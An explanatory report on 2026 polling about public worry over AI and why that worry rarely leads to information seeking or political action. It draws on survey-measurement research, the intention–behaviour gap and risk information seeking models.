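# Why public concern about AI rarely turns into information seeking or action

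## What counts as concern, information seeking and action?

Most people in the United States and Britain tell pollsters they worry about artificial intelligence (AI). Their worries range from lost jobs and fraud to the possibility that future systems could threaten human survival. Few of them look up the risks, and few write to a politician, join a campaign or attend a meeting about AI. Psychologists and political scientists have studied similar gaps on other subjects, including exercise, voting and climate change. Much of their debate is about whether a given number measures a feeling, an opinion, a plan or an action.

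Using AI to find information, such as asking a chatbot for tax advice, is different from seeking information about AI's risks, such as reading about how a chatbot might help someone build a weapon. Both are different from political action, such as phoning a senator's office about an AI bill. A person can do any of these without the other two, and what leads people to do one may not lead them to do another.

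### From a worry to a deed

Concern is a worry that a person states in answer to a survey question. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. This figure does not measure how often they think about the threat.

Issue salience is how high a subject ranks among the problems people name or vote on, so a voter can be very concerned about AI and still rank it below other issues. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that living costs ranked well ahead of AI in a survey by the polling centre AP-NORC just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), written for the pollster Gallup, found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war.

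Information seeking is a deliberate effort to learn about a risk, so hearing a radio item by chance doesn't count. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI polling, notes that Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people what they have done to learn more about AI. Even that question measures information seeking about risk only loosely, since a person may take a course on AI to use it at work and learn nothing about its dangers. Information seeking is also distinct from what researchers call information insufficiency, the feeling that one knows less than one needs to.

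Supporting a policy means agreeing that somebody else, usually a government, should do something. Quinnipiac pollsters found that 86% of respondents favoured independent safety standards for AI companies, but respondents could say so without doing anything further themselves.

An intention is a plan for one's own conduct. In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) distinguish goal intentions, which are instructions to oneself to reach some outcome ("I want to do something about AI"), from behavioural intentions, which are instructions to oneself to perform a particular act ("I'll sign that petition tonight"). Polls on AI often measure something vaguer than either. For instance, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) published a survey of Americans' willingness to engage with science related to AI, but people can be willing to engage without having decided what they will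 do or when.

Observed action is behaviour that other people can check, such as signing a petition for AI rules or registering to speak at a hearing about an AI data centre. Reported action is what people tell a pollster they did, and it is weaker evidence.

Most of the available data are about opinions rather than behaviour. Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of 189 public opinion surveys about AI from 2014 to 2023 and found that 88% of the questions dealt with what people know or believe, 4% with what they feel and 7% with behaviour.

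### Actions by cost

Political acts differ greatly in what they demand of people. The table lists seven, roughly from least to most demanding, with the record that could confirm each act took place.

| Action on AI | What it costs | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to friends or family | A few minutes, perhaps some awkwardness | Almost nothing except the other person's memory |
| Signing a petition | A minute and a name | The organiser's list |
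| Writing to a representative | Half an hour, and working out what to ask for | The office's correspondence log |
| Giving money | The sum itself | The recipient's accounts |
| Voting on the issue | A preferred candidate's positions on everything else | Public records show who voted, but not why |
| Attending a meeting | An evening and the journey | A sign-in sheet |
| Protesting | Much of a day, public exposure, sometimes legal risk | Crowd counts, seldom names |

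The order would change from one person to the next. A well-paid parent of small children may find fifty dollars easier to spare than an evening. Voting is different because someone who votes anyway makes no extra trip, but they have to let AI outweigh issues such as taxes or healthcare.

Surveys often obscure these differences. *Measuring Political Participation* (Persson and Solevid, 2013) used a fairly typical index of eleven activities, including voting, petitions, demonstrations, donations and contacts with politicians, and gave each person one point per activity. On such a scale, a signature counts as much as a year of work in a party. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), a review of the psychological evidence, found that intentions predict behaviour less well as the goal gets harder. Poll respondents' statements that they would march against AI are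 therefore a less reliable guide to what they will do than statements that they would sign something.

### What a survey answer can show

The wording of a question can change people's answers, sometimes by a lot. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put versions of other pollsters' AI questions to 2,444 US adults. YouGov had found 58–61% support for a pause on certain AI research. One version of its question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter asking for a pause. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" had signed, added that other technology leaders disagreed, and found 51% support. Differences between the samples may account for part of the drop, since one of YouGov's versions had also mentioned opposition and still drew 60% support. The gap was much larger on whether AI would do more good than harm, with 48% expecting more good in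 Rethink Priorities' poll, compared with 9% in a Monmouth University poll. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and offered fewer answer options, though it had also polled earlier and questioned fewer people.

The answer options also affect what counts as concern. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited. The question measures the balance between the two feelings but not their strength, so someone who is very excited and very concerned is grouped with someone who is slightly excited and slightly concerned.

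Worry prompted by a survey question also differs from worry people already have. YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities suspected that some respondents were rating how bad extinction would be, others how likely it was, and others how anxious they felt. So in 2023 it asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects of any kind, and 72% answered a little or not at all. When it surveyed about 5,600 adults in early 2025, worry had risen, but a majority still worried only a little or less. Rethink Priorities didn't ask a matching question about other problems in 2023, so it's unclear whether AI is unusual or whether people rarely worry about public issues in their daily lives. Even the question about daily worry brings up AI, so only an open question, in which people name problems in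 their own words, comes close to measuring unprompted worry.

Some people answer survey questions without having an opinion. The polling firm Ipsos regularly adds an invented politician to its surveys, and in 2022, 12% of respondents said they knew a great deal or a fair amount about the candidate. An "I don't know" option lets such people avoid making up an answer, but Dreksler and colleagues found one in only 11% of AI survey questions. People do use the option when pollsters offer it. Eileen Yam of Pew told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the share who are not sure reaches roughly 20% on some AI questions.

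A further problem with questions about behaviour is that people claim good deeds they have not done. After the 2008 US presidential election, 78% of respondents in a leading national survey said they had voted, but the real figure was about 57%. In *Validation*, Ansolabehere and Hersh (2012) investigated why by having a data firm match the respondents of another 2008 survey to official voter records in all fifty states. Forgetting did not explain the false claims, because hardly any voters said they had not voted. Like actual voters, the non-voters who claimed to have voted tended to be educated, partisan and interested in politics. This similarity distorts research on what makes people vote. The usual predictors explained only a third to a half as much of actual voting as of reported voting.

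Researchers have done less of this checking for petitions and protests. Persson and Solevid ran an experiment with 640 members of a Swedish online panel. Some could answer only yes or no about each activity, while others could also say that they had done it before the past year or would consider doing it. Adding these options cut the average number of reported activities from 4.4 to 3.8. The drop was similar across levels of education and political interest, so they inferred that over-reporting inflates totals but leaves correlations intact. That conflicts with the American result, but they had no official records to check against and their panel was unusually political, so the voter-file study is the better guide, at least for voting. Survey estimates also depend on who agrees to take part. In Statistics Norway's *The effect of nonresponse and measurement errors on turnout estimates*, survey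 answers matched the official register 96% of the time on average, and the larger error came from non-voters who never answered the survey.

People who worry more about AI also act more, or say they do. Worry could cause the action, but an interest in politics could also produce both. Or the action could come first, as when someone joins a group to meet people and then comes to share its fears. Over-reporting alone can create a correlation if the same people exaggerate both their worry and their actions. Asking about worry first and action months later helps show which came first, but it does not rule out common causes. To do that, researchers have to change the level of worry in a randomly chosen group and see whether its behaviour changes more than that of a comparison group.

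### The gap between intending and doing

*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviews 47 experiments of this sort on intentions. In each, researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a treatment that significantly strengthened their intention to do something, then compared the groups' later behaviour. On average, intentions rose by *d* = 0.66 and behaviour by *d* = 0.36, where *d* is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention, but higher than only about 64% on behaviour. This shortfall is called the intention–behaviour gap.

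Part of the 0.36 may not be due to intention. Conner and Norman point to 15 further experiments in the same review in which the treatment hardly changed intentions (*d* = 0.07) but behaviour still changed by 0.20. However, treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more (*r* = .57), which is some reason to think intentions affect behaviour.

Two later reviews did the same analysis for narrower sets of behaviours. Rhodes and Dickau (2012) found 11 experiments on physical activity, with a rise of 0.45 in intention and just 0.15 in behaviour. McDermott and colleagues (2016) found rises of 0.64 and 0.41 across 25 experiments on exercise or healthy eating. Conner and Norman, who report both reviews, still regard the 2006 analysis as the most comprehensive. Signing a petition may be easier to influence than exercise or diet because it is a single act rather than a habit.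 Attempts to change attitudes have had larger effects on occasional behaviours such as cancer screening than on daily ones such as diet. The 0.36 figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for AI activism.

Most of the gap between intention and action comes from people who intend to act and don't, whom Sheeran and Webb call "inclined abstainers"; unplanned action contributes little. Some of these people forget. In one laboratory study, 8% of young, healthy participants failed to carry out an intended act after a five-second delay, and 24% failed when something else divided their attention. Others miss a brief opportunity, put the thing off or have second thoughts. People are more likely to act on intentions that stay the same over time. In one study, the correlation between intention and behaviour was .60 among people with stable intentions and .27 among those whose intentions wavered.

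Researchers also distinguish three beliefs about the action itself. Self-efficacy is the belief that you can carry out an action, such as writing a sensible letter about AI to your representative. Response efficacy is the belief that the action would reduce the risk, for instance that the letter would make AI safer. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can bring about the change it wants, and a person may hold it while thinking a single letter useless. According to Sheeran and Webb, self-efficacy does not reliably determine whether people act on an intention they already have. It may matter more for whether they form the intention.

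Ruth, an invented survey respondent, runs a school office in Ohio. When a pollster calls in June, she says she is "very concerned" about AI, so she counts towards the headline figure on concern. She names the price of groceries as her most important problem, so she doesn't add to the measure of AI's salience. She supports independent safety standards. Last week she happened to see a television report on AI after the weather, but she has not looked anything up, so she would answer no to a careful question about information seeking. A friend has sent her a petition for AI safety rules, and she tells the pollster she will sign it this week.

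Ruth opens the link to the AI petition on the bus, but she loses the signal and forgets to sign before it closes on Friday. Her name isn't on the organiser's list, so she counts as an inclined abstainer, someone who meant to act but didn't. In October another survey asks whether she has signed a petition about AI in the past year. If the only options are yes and no, she may well say yes, because she thinks of herself as someone who signs such petitions. Her answer would then add to the measured correlation between worry and action, even though she didn't act. She might have answered accurately if the survey had included an option such as "have not, but would".

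What would have got Ruth to sign the petition depends on why she didn't. She already agrees with it, so persuasion, which changes what people think, would add little. She needs mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act, and a second message from her friend on Thursday evening might have been enough. If she had closed the page because she thought petitions never change anything (low response efficacy), the organiser's list would look the same, but a reminder would have done little to change her mind.

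## How wide is the gap between concern about AI and action on it?

In spring 2026, four in five Americans told pollsters they were concerned about AI, but only about one in a hundred named technology as the country's most important problem. The gaps for gun violence and drug addiction are about as wide. Pollsters seldom ask people whether they have acted on their worry about AI, so the number who have is harder to estimate.

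### How worried people say they are

The broadest recent figure comes from a Quinnipiac University Poll of 1,397 US adults, conducted by phone between 19 and 23 March 2026. Asked "How concerned are you about AI?", 38% said very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned. About a week later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to tick any words on a list that described how they felt about advances in AI. Only 47% ticked "concerned", while 54% ticked "cautious". Someone who is mildly worried can easily tell a caller they are "somewhat concerned" but not tick "concerned" on a list. The 38% who are very concerned are probably a better guide to how many people might act.

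Questions about human extinction produce an even wider range of answers. In September, Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and again 38% were very concerned. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), from a progressive news site, reports a lower figure from the same month. In March, YouGov had asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), from an online magazine, reports a poll that asked 3,008 registered voters how likely extinction was.

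| Poll (all 2026) | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Reported by Common Dreams, September | Fear that AI could end humanity | 63% |
| YouGov, March | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| The Argument, May–June | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

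A person can agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival while thinking the chance is tiny, but calling extinction likely is a much stronger claim. Some of the difference between March and September could be a real change in opinion, but the 73% still doesn't measure the share of Americans who expect AI to kill everyone.

Offering a middle answer also affects the results. About four in ten Americans lean negative about AI when they can choose one, compared with just over half when they can't. In September, Quinnipiac offered no middle answer and found 53% expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expecting more good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a yearly survey with Bentley University, found that 52% expected equal amounts of harm and good, 39% more harm, and 9% more good. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic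 about AI's Impact* (2026) offered a similar middle answer to 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and found 42% expecting a negative impact on the country over ten years and 17% a positive one.

Poll results vary less on the pace of development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held that view in February, with 16% not sure. YouGov (2026) found 71% in a poll of 9–11 May. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported 64% from AP-NORC's late-September poll of 2,140 adults, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Fewer people want development stopped than think it is moving too fast. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September, 47% of respondents chose slowing development down, and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated.

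King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 UK residents aged 16 and over in April and found that 41% were afraid of AI, 48% would rather avoid technologies based on it, and 24% thought it positive for humanity. "Afraid" is a stronger word than "concerned", so the 41% doesn't mean that Britons worry half as much as Americans. The pollster Ipsos asks the same questions in both countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on those surveys and groups North American and European countries together, with high nervousness and low excitement about AI.

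### Which way concern is moving

Our World in Data, a research and data publisher, points out that long-term, comparable opinion data on AI is rare. Pew's question on whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI is one of the few asked over several years. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. It has moved by only a point or two since, and was 52% again in June 2026.

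In other surveys, the trend in concern depends heavily on the starting year. In Gallup's survey with Bentley, the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Concern fell by nine points if measured from 2023 to 2025, but rose by eight if measured from 2025 to 2026. Quinnipiac's question has no 2023 figure, so it shows only the later rise, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

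Averages can also hide different trends among groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The two groups were about equally worried in 2023, so the political divide on this question is new.

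The Seismic Foundation, a group that works on public awareness of AI risk, is often credited with the claim that worry about losing control of AI has halved. None of the repeated questions above shows a fall that steep, but they don't refute the claim, because people can fear losing control of AI without fearing extinction. Changes in wording alone can move answers by tens of points, as the extinction questions show, so a halving is evidence of a change in opinion only if pollsters asked similar samples the same question both times.

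Several of the high figures from autumn 2026 also come from questions with no earlier results to compare. Quinnipiac's 73% on human survival can't be compared with its 80% from March, because the March question was about AI in general. Quinnipiac did repeat its question on harm and good in daily life, and the result went from 55% to 53%, which it describes as little changed. The figures on pace were also about the same in February and September.

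Some polls suggest that concern has risen over a longer period. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. YouGov also described concern as rising in the headline of *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reported a poll from 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Most likely, concern grew between 2025 and early 2026, mostly on the left, and rose less in the autumn than the headlines suggest.

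### Where AI ranks among public problems

Each month Gallup asks Americans an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). Staff sort the answers into categories, and one person's answer can count in more than one. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* results for September 2026, 30% of respondents named the government or poor leadership, 13% inflation, 11% the economy in general and 10% immigration. "Advancement of computers/technology" got 1%. Gallup has no separate category for AI and may count an answer such as "AI taking our jobs" under unemployment, so the share naming AI could be somewhat higher.

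Even when The Argument's pollsters let voters name two top issues, only 6% chose AI, far fewer than the 27% who thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and chose AI, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expect extinction. Among the other voters, about one in eighteen chose it. Both fractions are rough because the published percentages are rounded, but people who expect extinction seem hardly more likely than anyone else to treat AI as a priority.

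Some people who say they are concerned about AI but don't act on it may not hold the belief very firmly. Another explanation, from Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, is that a danger stays theoretical to voters until they see it affect their own lives.

Even problems that people call very serious often rank low. In April 2026, Pew Research Center asked whether each of thirteen problems was "a very big problem for the country" (*How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time*, 2026). AI was not among them, so the table uses Quinnipiac's "very concerned" figure for AI, which is only a rough equivalent. The last column gives Gallup's results for the same month.

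| Problem | Very big problem (Pew) | Named as most important problem (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability of health care | 73% | 3% |
| Inflation | 66% | 11% |
| Federal budget deficit | 64% | 2% |
| Drug addiction | 55% | Less than 1% |
| Gun violence | 49% | Less than 1% |
| Climate change | 39% | 1% |
| Illegal immigration | 38% | 11% |
| AI | 38% very concerned (Quinnipiac) | 1% (computers and technology) |

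Gallup's categories are sometimes broader than Pew's, as with immigration, but that difference can't explain such a strong pattern. The gap for AI is similar to the gap for climate change, and the gaps for drug addiction and gun violence are at least as large. The exceptions are inflation and immigration, which many people name without being asked about them.

Party conflict alone doesn't explain why people put immigration first. Climate change divides the parties more sharply, yet hardly anyone names it first. Illegal immigration was called a very big problem by 60% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats, compared with 14% and 63% for climate change. Concern also doesn't necessarily become priority over time. Pew's figure for climate change was 40% in 2016, 48% in 2019 and 39% in 2026. AI could likewise remain an issue for years that large majorities worry about but very few people put first.

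### What is known about action

Issue rankings measure priorities, and a person can sign a petition about AI without ranking it among their top two issues. A direct measure of action would be the share of adults who, in the past year, have signed something, written to a politician, given money, attended a protest or changed their vote because of AI. Neither Quinnipiac's nor AP-NORC's release gives this figure. Their questions about behaviour are mostly about using AI tools. Quinnipiac found that 51% of Americans had used AI to research topics they were curious about, and Labow reports that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

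The evidence available in place of the missing figure is weaker. Organisers can count signatures and marchers, but these totals don't show what share of worried people took part, and the same enthusiast may be counted in several of them. Polls on willingness to get involved cover the whole population, but at best they measure plans. Together, the rankings and the organisers' counts make it likely that only a small minority of concerned Americans have done anything political about AI, but they don't show whether that minority is nearer 2% or 15%.

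Climate change is a useful comparison because pollsters have asked people directly what they have done about it. In April 2021, Pew asked Americans whether they had given money, contacted an elected official, volunteered or attended a rally in the past year to help address climate change. The share who said they had done at least one of these was 32% among Generation Z adults, 28% among millennials, 23% in Generation X, and 21% among baby boomers and older people. In the same month, 40% of adults called climate change a very big problem. The number of people who reported acting was therefore more than half the number who were strongly concerned, though they were not necessarily the same people, and some will have overstated what they did.

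That gap is narrower than the one between concern and priority, because a single donation was enough to count. Applying the climate ratio to AI would be a mistake, since climate organisations had spent decades building membership lists and asking for money by 2021, and people worried about AI have fewer such groups to join. But the climate figures show that a substantial minority can report acting on an issue that ranks very low in Gallup's open question, so AI's 1% is poor evidence that nobody acts on it.

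Participation in ordinary civic life is also low. More than a third of eligible Americans did not vote in the 2008 presidential election, even though voting has a fixed date, an official venue and months of national publicity. Writing to a senator about AI has none of these, so some gap between worry and action would exist even if people took AI as seriously as any other political issue. To find out whether the gap is unusually wide for AI, a pollster would have to ask the same people Pew's four questions about AI, climate change and one or two other issues.

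### Did the autumn of 2026 change this?

AI was prominent in the news that autumn. Quinnipiac's September poll followed warnings about rogue AI agents, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Yet the share of Gallup respondents who named technology barely rose, from less than half a percent in May, June and July to 1% in August and September. A change that small could be chance. Gallup's September interviews also began at the start of the month, which may have been too early to capture much of the effect of this news.

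In polls closer to the midterm elections of 3 November, voters ranked other issues above AI. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) found that clear majorities in both parties also called the future of democracy very important to their vote. AI was still not among the top issues in Gallup's late-October ranking, which came after the September warnings.

The election was also in large part a vote on the president. Pew surveyed 5,062 adults between 28 September and 4 October and found that 44% of voters saw their vote as one against Donald Trump, whose approval rating was 30% (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*).

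Even a voter who put AI first would have had trouble choosing a party on that basis. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas, and AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers, at 24%. People who see little difference between the parties on an issue have little reason to switch parties over it, even if they feel strongly about it.

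Data centres, a local issue, prompted more action. The Associated Press story reports that they were prominent in major races, and a dispute over a building site gives voters something specific to support or oppose. National issue rankings can miss this, because someone who votes against a candidate over a data centre may give electricity bills as the reason.

Jain thinks AI's low rank could change abruptly. He compares it with abortion before 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationally. Polls had shown that ending *Roe* was unpopular, but they gave little sign of how much it would hurt Republicans. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that the equivalent event for AI would be a crisis. Abortion is an imperfect precedent, since large organisations on both sides had been mobilising voters over it for decades. If a crisis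 did push AI up the rankings, far fewer groups might be ready to turn the new attention into votes.

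## How is worry about a risk supposed to lead people to look for information?

Communication researchers think worry about a risk makes people feel that they know too little, which leads them to look for information. Griffin, Dunwoody and Neuwirth (1999), in *Proposed model of the relationship of risk information seeking and processing*, set out the best-known account of why some worried people do this and others don't, the Risk Information Seeking and Processing model (RISP). They had health information in mind, but other researchers have since applied the model to polluted rivers, flooding, vaccines, climate change and, recently, AI. The evidence supports some parts of the model much better than others. People who think others expect them to be informed do tend to look for information, but the feeling of knowing too little predicts information seeking less reliably.

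### From hazard to search

Dana, a hypothetical angler, eats the fish she catches in Lake Michigan. She hears that the fish may contain polychlorinated biphenyls, toxic chemicals that persist in the Great Lakes although the United States banned them in the 1970s. The risk information seeking and processing (RISP) model divides what happens next into steps.

Dana starts by judging how likely the hazard is to harm her and how serious the harm would be. Her income and politics may affect this judgement. If the danger seems real, she worries. In the original model, worry raises the amount she thinks she needs to know rather than directly making her look for information.

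Other people can raise that amount too. Informational subjective norms are a person's beliefs about whether people who matter to them expect them to be informed about a risk. Dana's pregnant sister might expect Dana to find out whether the fish is safe before serving it. Dana could feel that pressure even if she isn't worried herself.

She then compares what she knows with what she would need to know to deal with the risk. The amount she would need is her sufficiency threshold, and the shortfall is her information insufficiency. This step comes from the heuristic-systematic model, which is associated with the psychologist Shelly Chaiken. In that theory, people judge things either by quick rules of thumb or by slower analysis, and put in only as much effort as they need to feel confident enough. An angler who throws her catch back can feel confident enough while knowing very little.

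Even if Dana feels a gap, she may not search. She may distrust the channels, or places where she could look, because she thinks that newspapers exaggerate or that the state health agency protects the fishing industry. She may also doubt her own capacity to gather information. If she expects pages of toxicology statistics, she may give up before she starts. RISP treats beliefs about channels and about one's own capacity as moderators, which strengthen or weaken the link between feeling a gap and searching.

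People can put more or less effort into looking for information. Dunwoody and Griffin (2015), in *Risk Information Seeking and Processing Model*, give watching a risk story on a regular morning news programme as an example of routine seeking. Non-routine seeking is deliberate and goes beyond a person's usual sources, for instance by contacting a health agency. The distinction seems to matter in practice. *A meta-analytical review of the relationship* (2024) combined studies of health information and found that deliberate seeking was associated with higher perceived risk and stronger perceived norms, but coming across information by chance was not.

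Dana can also read what she finds carefully, comparing the evidence on different fish (systematic processing), or carelessly, perhaps trusting a page because it looks official (heuristic processing). Griffin, Dunwoody and Neuwirth cared about this difference because they expected careful thought to produce longer-lasting attitudes and habits.

Dana may also avoid the subject, either because it frightens her or because she thinks the risk is trivial. Dunwoody and Griffin (2014), in *The role of channel beliefs in risk information seeking*, describe workers at a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant in northern England, some of whom showed little interest in learning about possible risks at work. Not knowing apparently helped them keep their anxiety down. Choo (2017) points out in *Seeking and avoiding information in a risky world* that avoidance can even be rational if a person could do nothing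 with the information, so beliefs about whether action works matter here too.

So even under the model, there are several reasons a worried person might not look anything up. Dana could worry but think she already knows enough, or she could feel ignorant but trust nobody to inform her.

There is decent evidence for the early steps. *Information Sufficiency and Risk Communication* (Griffin, Neuwirth and colleagues, 2004) reports a survey of residents of two Great Lakes cities, in which worry and perceived social expectations both predicted how much information people felt they needed. *Protection Motivation and Risk Communication* (Neuwirth, Dunwoody and Griffin, 2000) reports an experiment with 206 people on lighting as a possible threat to academic performance, in which information about how severe the consequences were led to more information seeking.

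### Measuring information insufficiency

To measure the gap, researchers usually ask people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they know about the risk now and how much they would need to know to understand it well enough for their purposes. Subtracting the first rating from the second causes two problems.

One problem is that people's ratings of their own knowledge limit how large a gap they can report between what they know and what they need to know. On a 100-point scale, someone who rates their knowledge at 90 can't report a gap above 10, while someone at 20 can report a gap of 80. The raw gap is therefore partly a measure of low self-rated knowledge. If educated people rate their knowledge higher, education will appear to reduce the felt need for information, even if it has no such effect.

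Subtracting knowledge from need also assumes that an extra point of knowledge reduces seeking by exactly as much as an extra point of need increases it. Extra knowledge may even increase seeking. Lu, Winneg and colleagues (2020), in *Intentions to Seek Information About the Influenza Vaccine*, note that learning about a subject can satisfy people, but can also show them how much more there is to learn.

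Many analysts therefore adjust the threshold for current knowledge. They use the whole sample to estimate the threshold that a person with a given amount of knowledge would typically report. This estimate is *a* + *b* × knowledge, where *a* and *b* are fitted to the data. Each person's adjusted score is their actual threshold minus the estimate.

Suppose that in some survey the predicted threshold is 40 + 0.5 × knowledge, and two invented respondents, A and B, give these ratings:

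| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge now | 30 | 70 |
| Knowledge needed (threshold) | 50 | 90 |
| Raw gap | 20 | 20 |
| Predicted threshold | 40 + 15 = 55 | 40 + 35 = 75 |
| Adjusted score | −5 | +15 |

A and B have the same raw gap, but A wants slightly less knowledge than is typical for someone with a knowledge rating of 30, and B wants much more than is typical for someone with a rating of 70. If insufficiency drives information seeking, A should search less than the average person with A's rating, and B should search more than the average person with B's.

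Analysts can put the knowledge and threshold ratings into one regression instead of calculating these scores separately. The regression estimates how each factor relates to an outcome while holding the others constant. The threshold then gets the same coefficient as the adjusted score would. Dunwoody and Griffin use this approach.

A drawback of the adjustment is that A's score is negative even though she says she needs 20 points more knowledge. The adjusted scores also average zero in every sample, so researchers have to go back to the raw ratings to tell whether a population feels badly informed. Researchers also differ in the method they use. Ai and Rosenthal's *A Comparison of Four Approaches to Modeling Information Insufficiency* uses large samples from Singapore and the United States to compare subtraction, regression, a separately calculated adjusted score and a direct question about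 the gap.

### Two related models

The psychologist Icek Ajzen developed the theory of planned behaviour to explain deliberate action in general. According to the theory, people's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, whether they think others believe they should do it, and how much control they think they have over doing it. They then act on that intention if they do have enough control. RISP's concept of informational subjective norms comes from this theory and refers to the social pressure people feel to be informed.

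Kahlor's Planned Risk Information Seeking Model (PRISM), from 2010, goes further by treating information seeking as a planned behaviour. According to *A Comparison of Women's and Men's Web-Based Information-Seeking Behaviors*, the model has seven predictors of the intention to seek information. Three come from Ajzen's theory: attitude towards seeking, social norms about it and perceived control over it. The others are perceived risk, emotion, perceived knowledge and perceived insufficiency.

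PRISM's main addition is a person's attitude towards seeking information. Dana may fear the chemicals in her fish and still expect reading about them to be tedious or useless. In PRISM, emotion can also directly affect the intention to seek information, so she could start reading just to calm herself down, without having thought about how much she needs to know.

In Kahlor's first test, on health risks in general, PRISM accounted for 59% of the variation in people's intention to seek information, more than RISP or the theory of planned behaviour did alone. But *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of an Extended Planned Risk Information Seeking Model* reports that insufficiency did not predict intention in that test. This result fits poorly with RISP, which gives insufficiency the central role.

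Ter Huurne and Gutteling's Framework of Risk Information Seeking, which came out of Dutch research on public responses to hazards, also gives less weight to the gap people feel in their knowledge and more to how they perceive the risk and whether they think they can protect themselves. Ter Huurne, Griffin and Gutteling (2009), in *Risk information seeking among US and Dutch residents*, used data from both countries to test a similar change to RISP, which added direct links from norms and emotion to information seeking. They concluded that these links were plausible.

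If norms work only through the gap people feel in their knowledge, a campaign has to persuade people that they know too little. If norms also affect information seeking directly, it may be enough for people to learn that their friends expect them to keep up with a subject.

### Which links hold up?

Dunwoody and Griffin compared results from two telephone surveys that used nearly identical questions. For the Great Lakes survey, interviewers asked residents of Milwaukee and Cleveland about contaminated fish, tap water or damage to the lakes, in three successive years starting in 1996–97. For the Watershed survey, they asked people near two urban rivers around Milwaukee about flooding or the rivers' ecology, in 1999–2000 and again a year later. Each wave had between 457 and 1,116 respondents.

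The table shows how strongly three of the model's factors were associated with information seeking. A coefficient of .36 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on that factor scored, on average, 0.36 standard deviations higher on information seeking, with the other factors held constant.

| Survey wave | Norms | Threshold (adjusted for knowledge) | Current knowledge | Variation in seeking explained by all factors |
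|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Lakes, year 1 | .36 | .20 | .09 | 26% |
| Great Lakes, year 2 | .32 | .21 | .14 | 27% |
| Great Lakes, year 3 | .40 | .16 | .11 | 29% |
| Watershed, year 1 | .16 | .24 | .20 | 25% |
| Watershed, year 2 | .20 | .24 | .22 | 25% |

Social norms about being informed predicted information seeking much more strongly than the threshold, the amount people think they need to know, in the Great Lakes survey. In the Watershed survey, the threshold was a slightly stronger predictor than norms. Insufficiency, the gap between the threshold and what people think they already know, predicted seeking better in these surveys than its later reputation would suggest. However, perceived knowledge had a positive coefficient in every wave, so people who thought they knew more also looked for more information. If insufficiency were a simple subtraction of knowledge from the threshold,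 they would have looked for less.

The two moderating beliefs predicted seeking less well, though Dunwoody and Griffin tested only their direct links with seeking, not whether they changed the effect of a felt gap. Beliefs about the media had almost no relationship with seeking. People with higher perceived capacity sought slightly less information in the Great Lakes survey and slightly more in the Watershed survey. The Great Lakes questions were about how easy it would be to get useful information, while the Watershed questions were about people's own skills, time and understanding. Dunwoody and Griffin suggest that people who think information is easy to get may see no need to put much effort into getting it.

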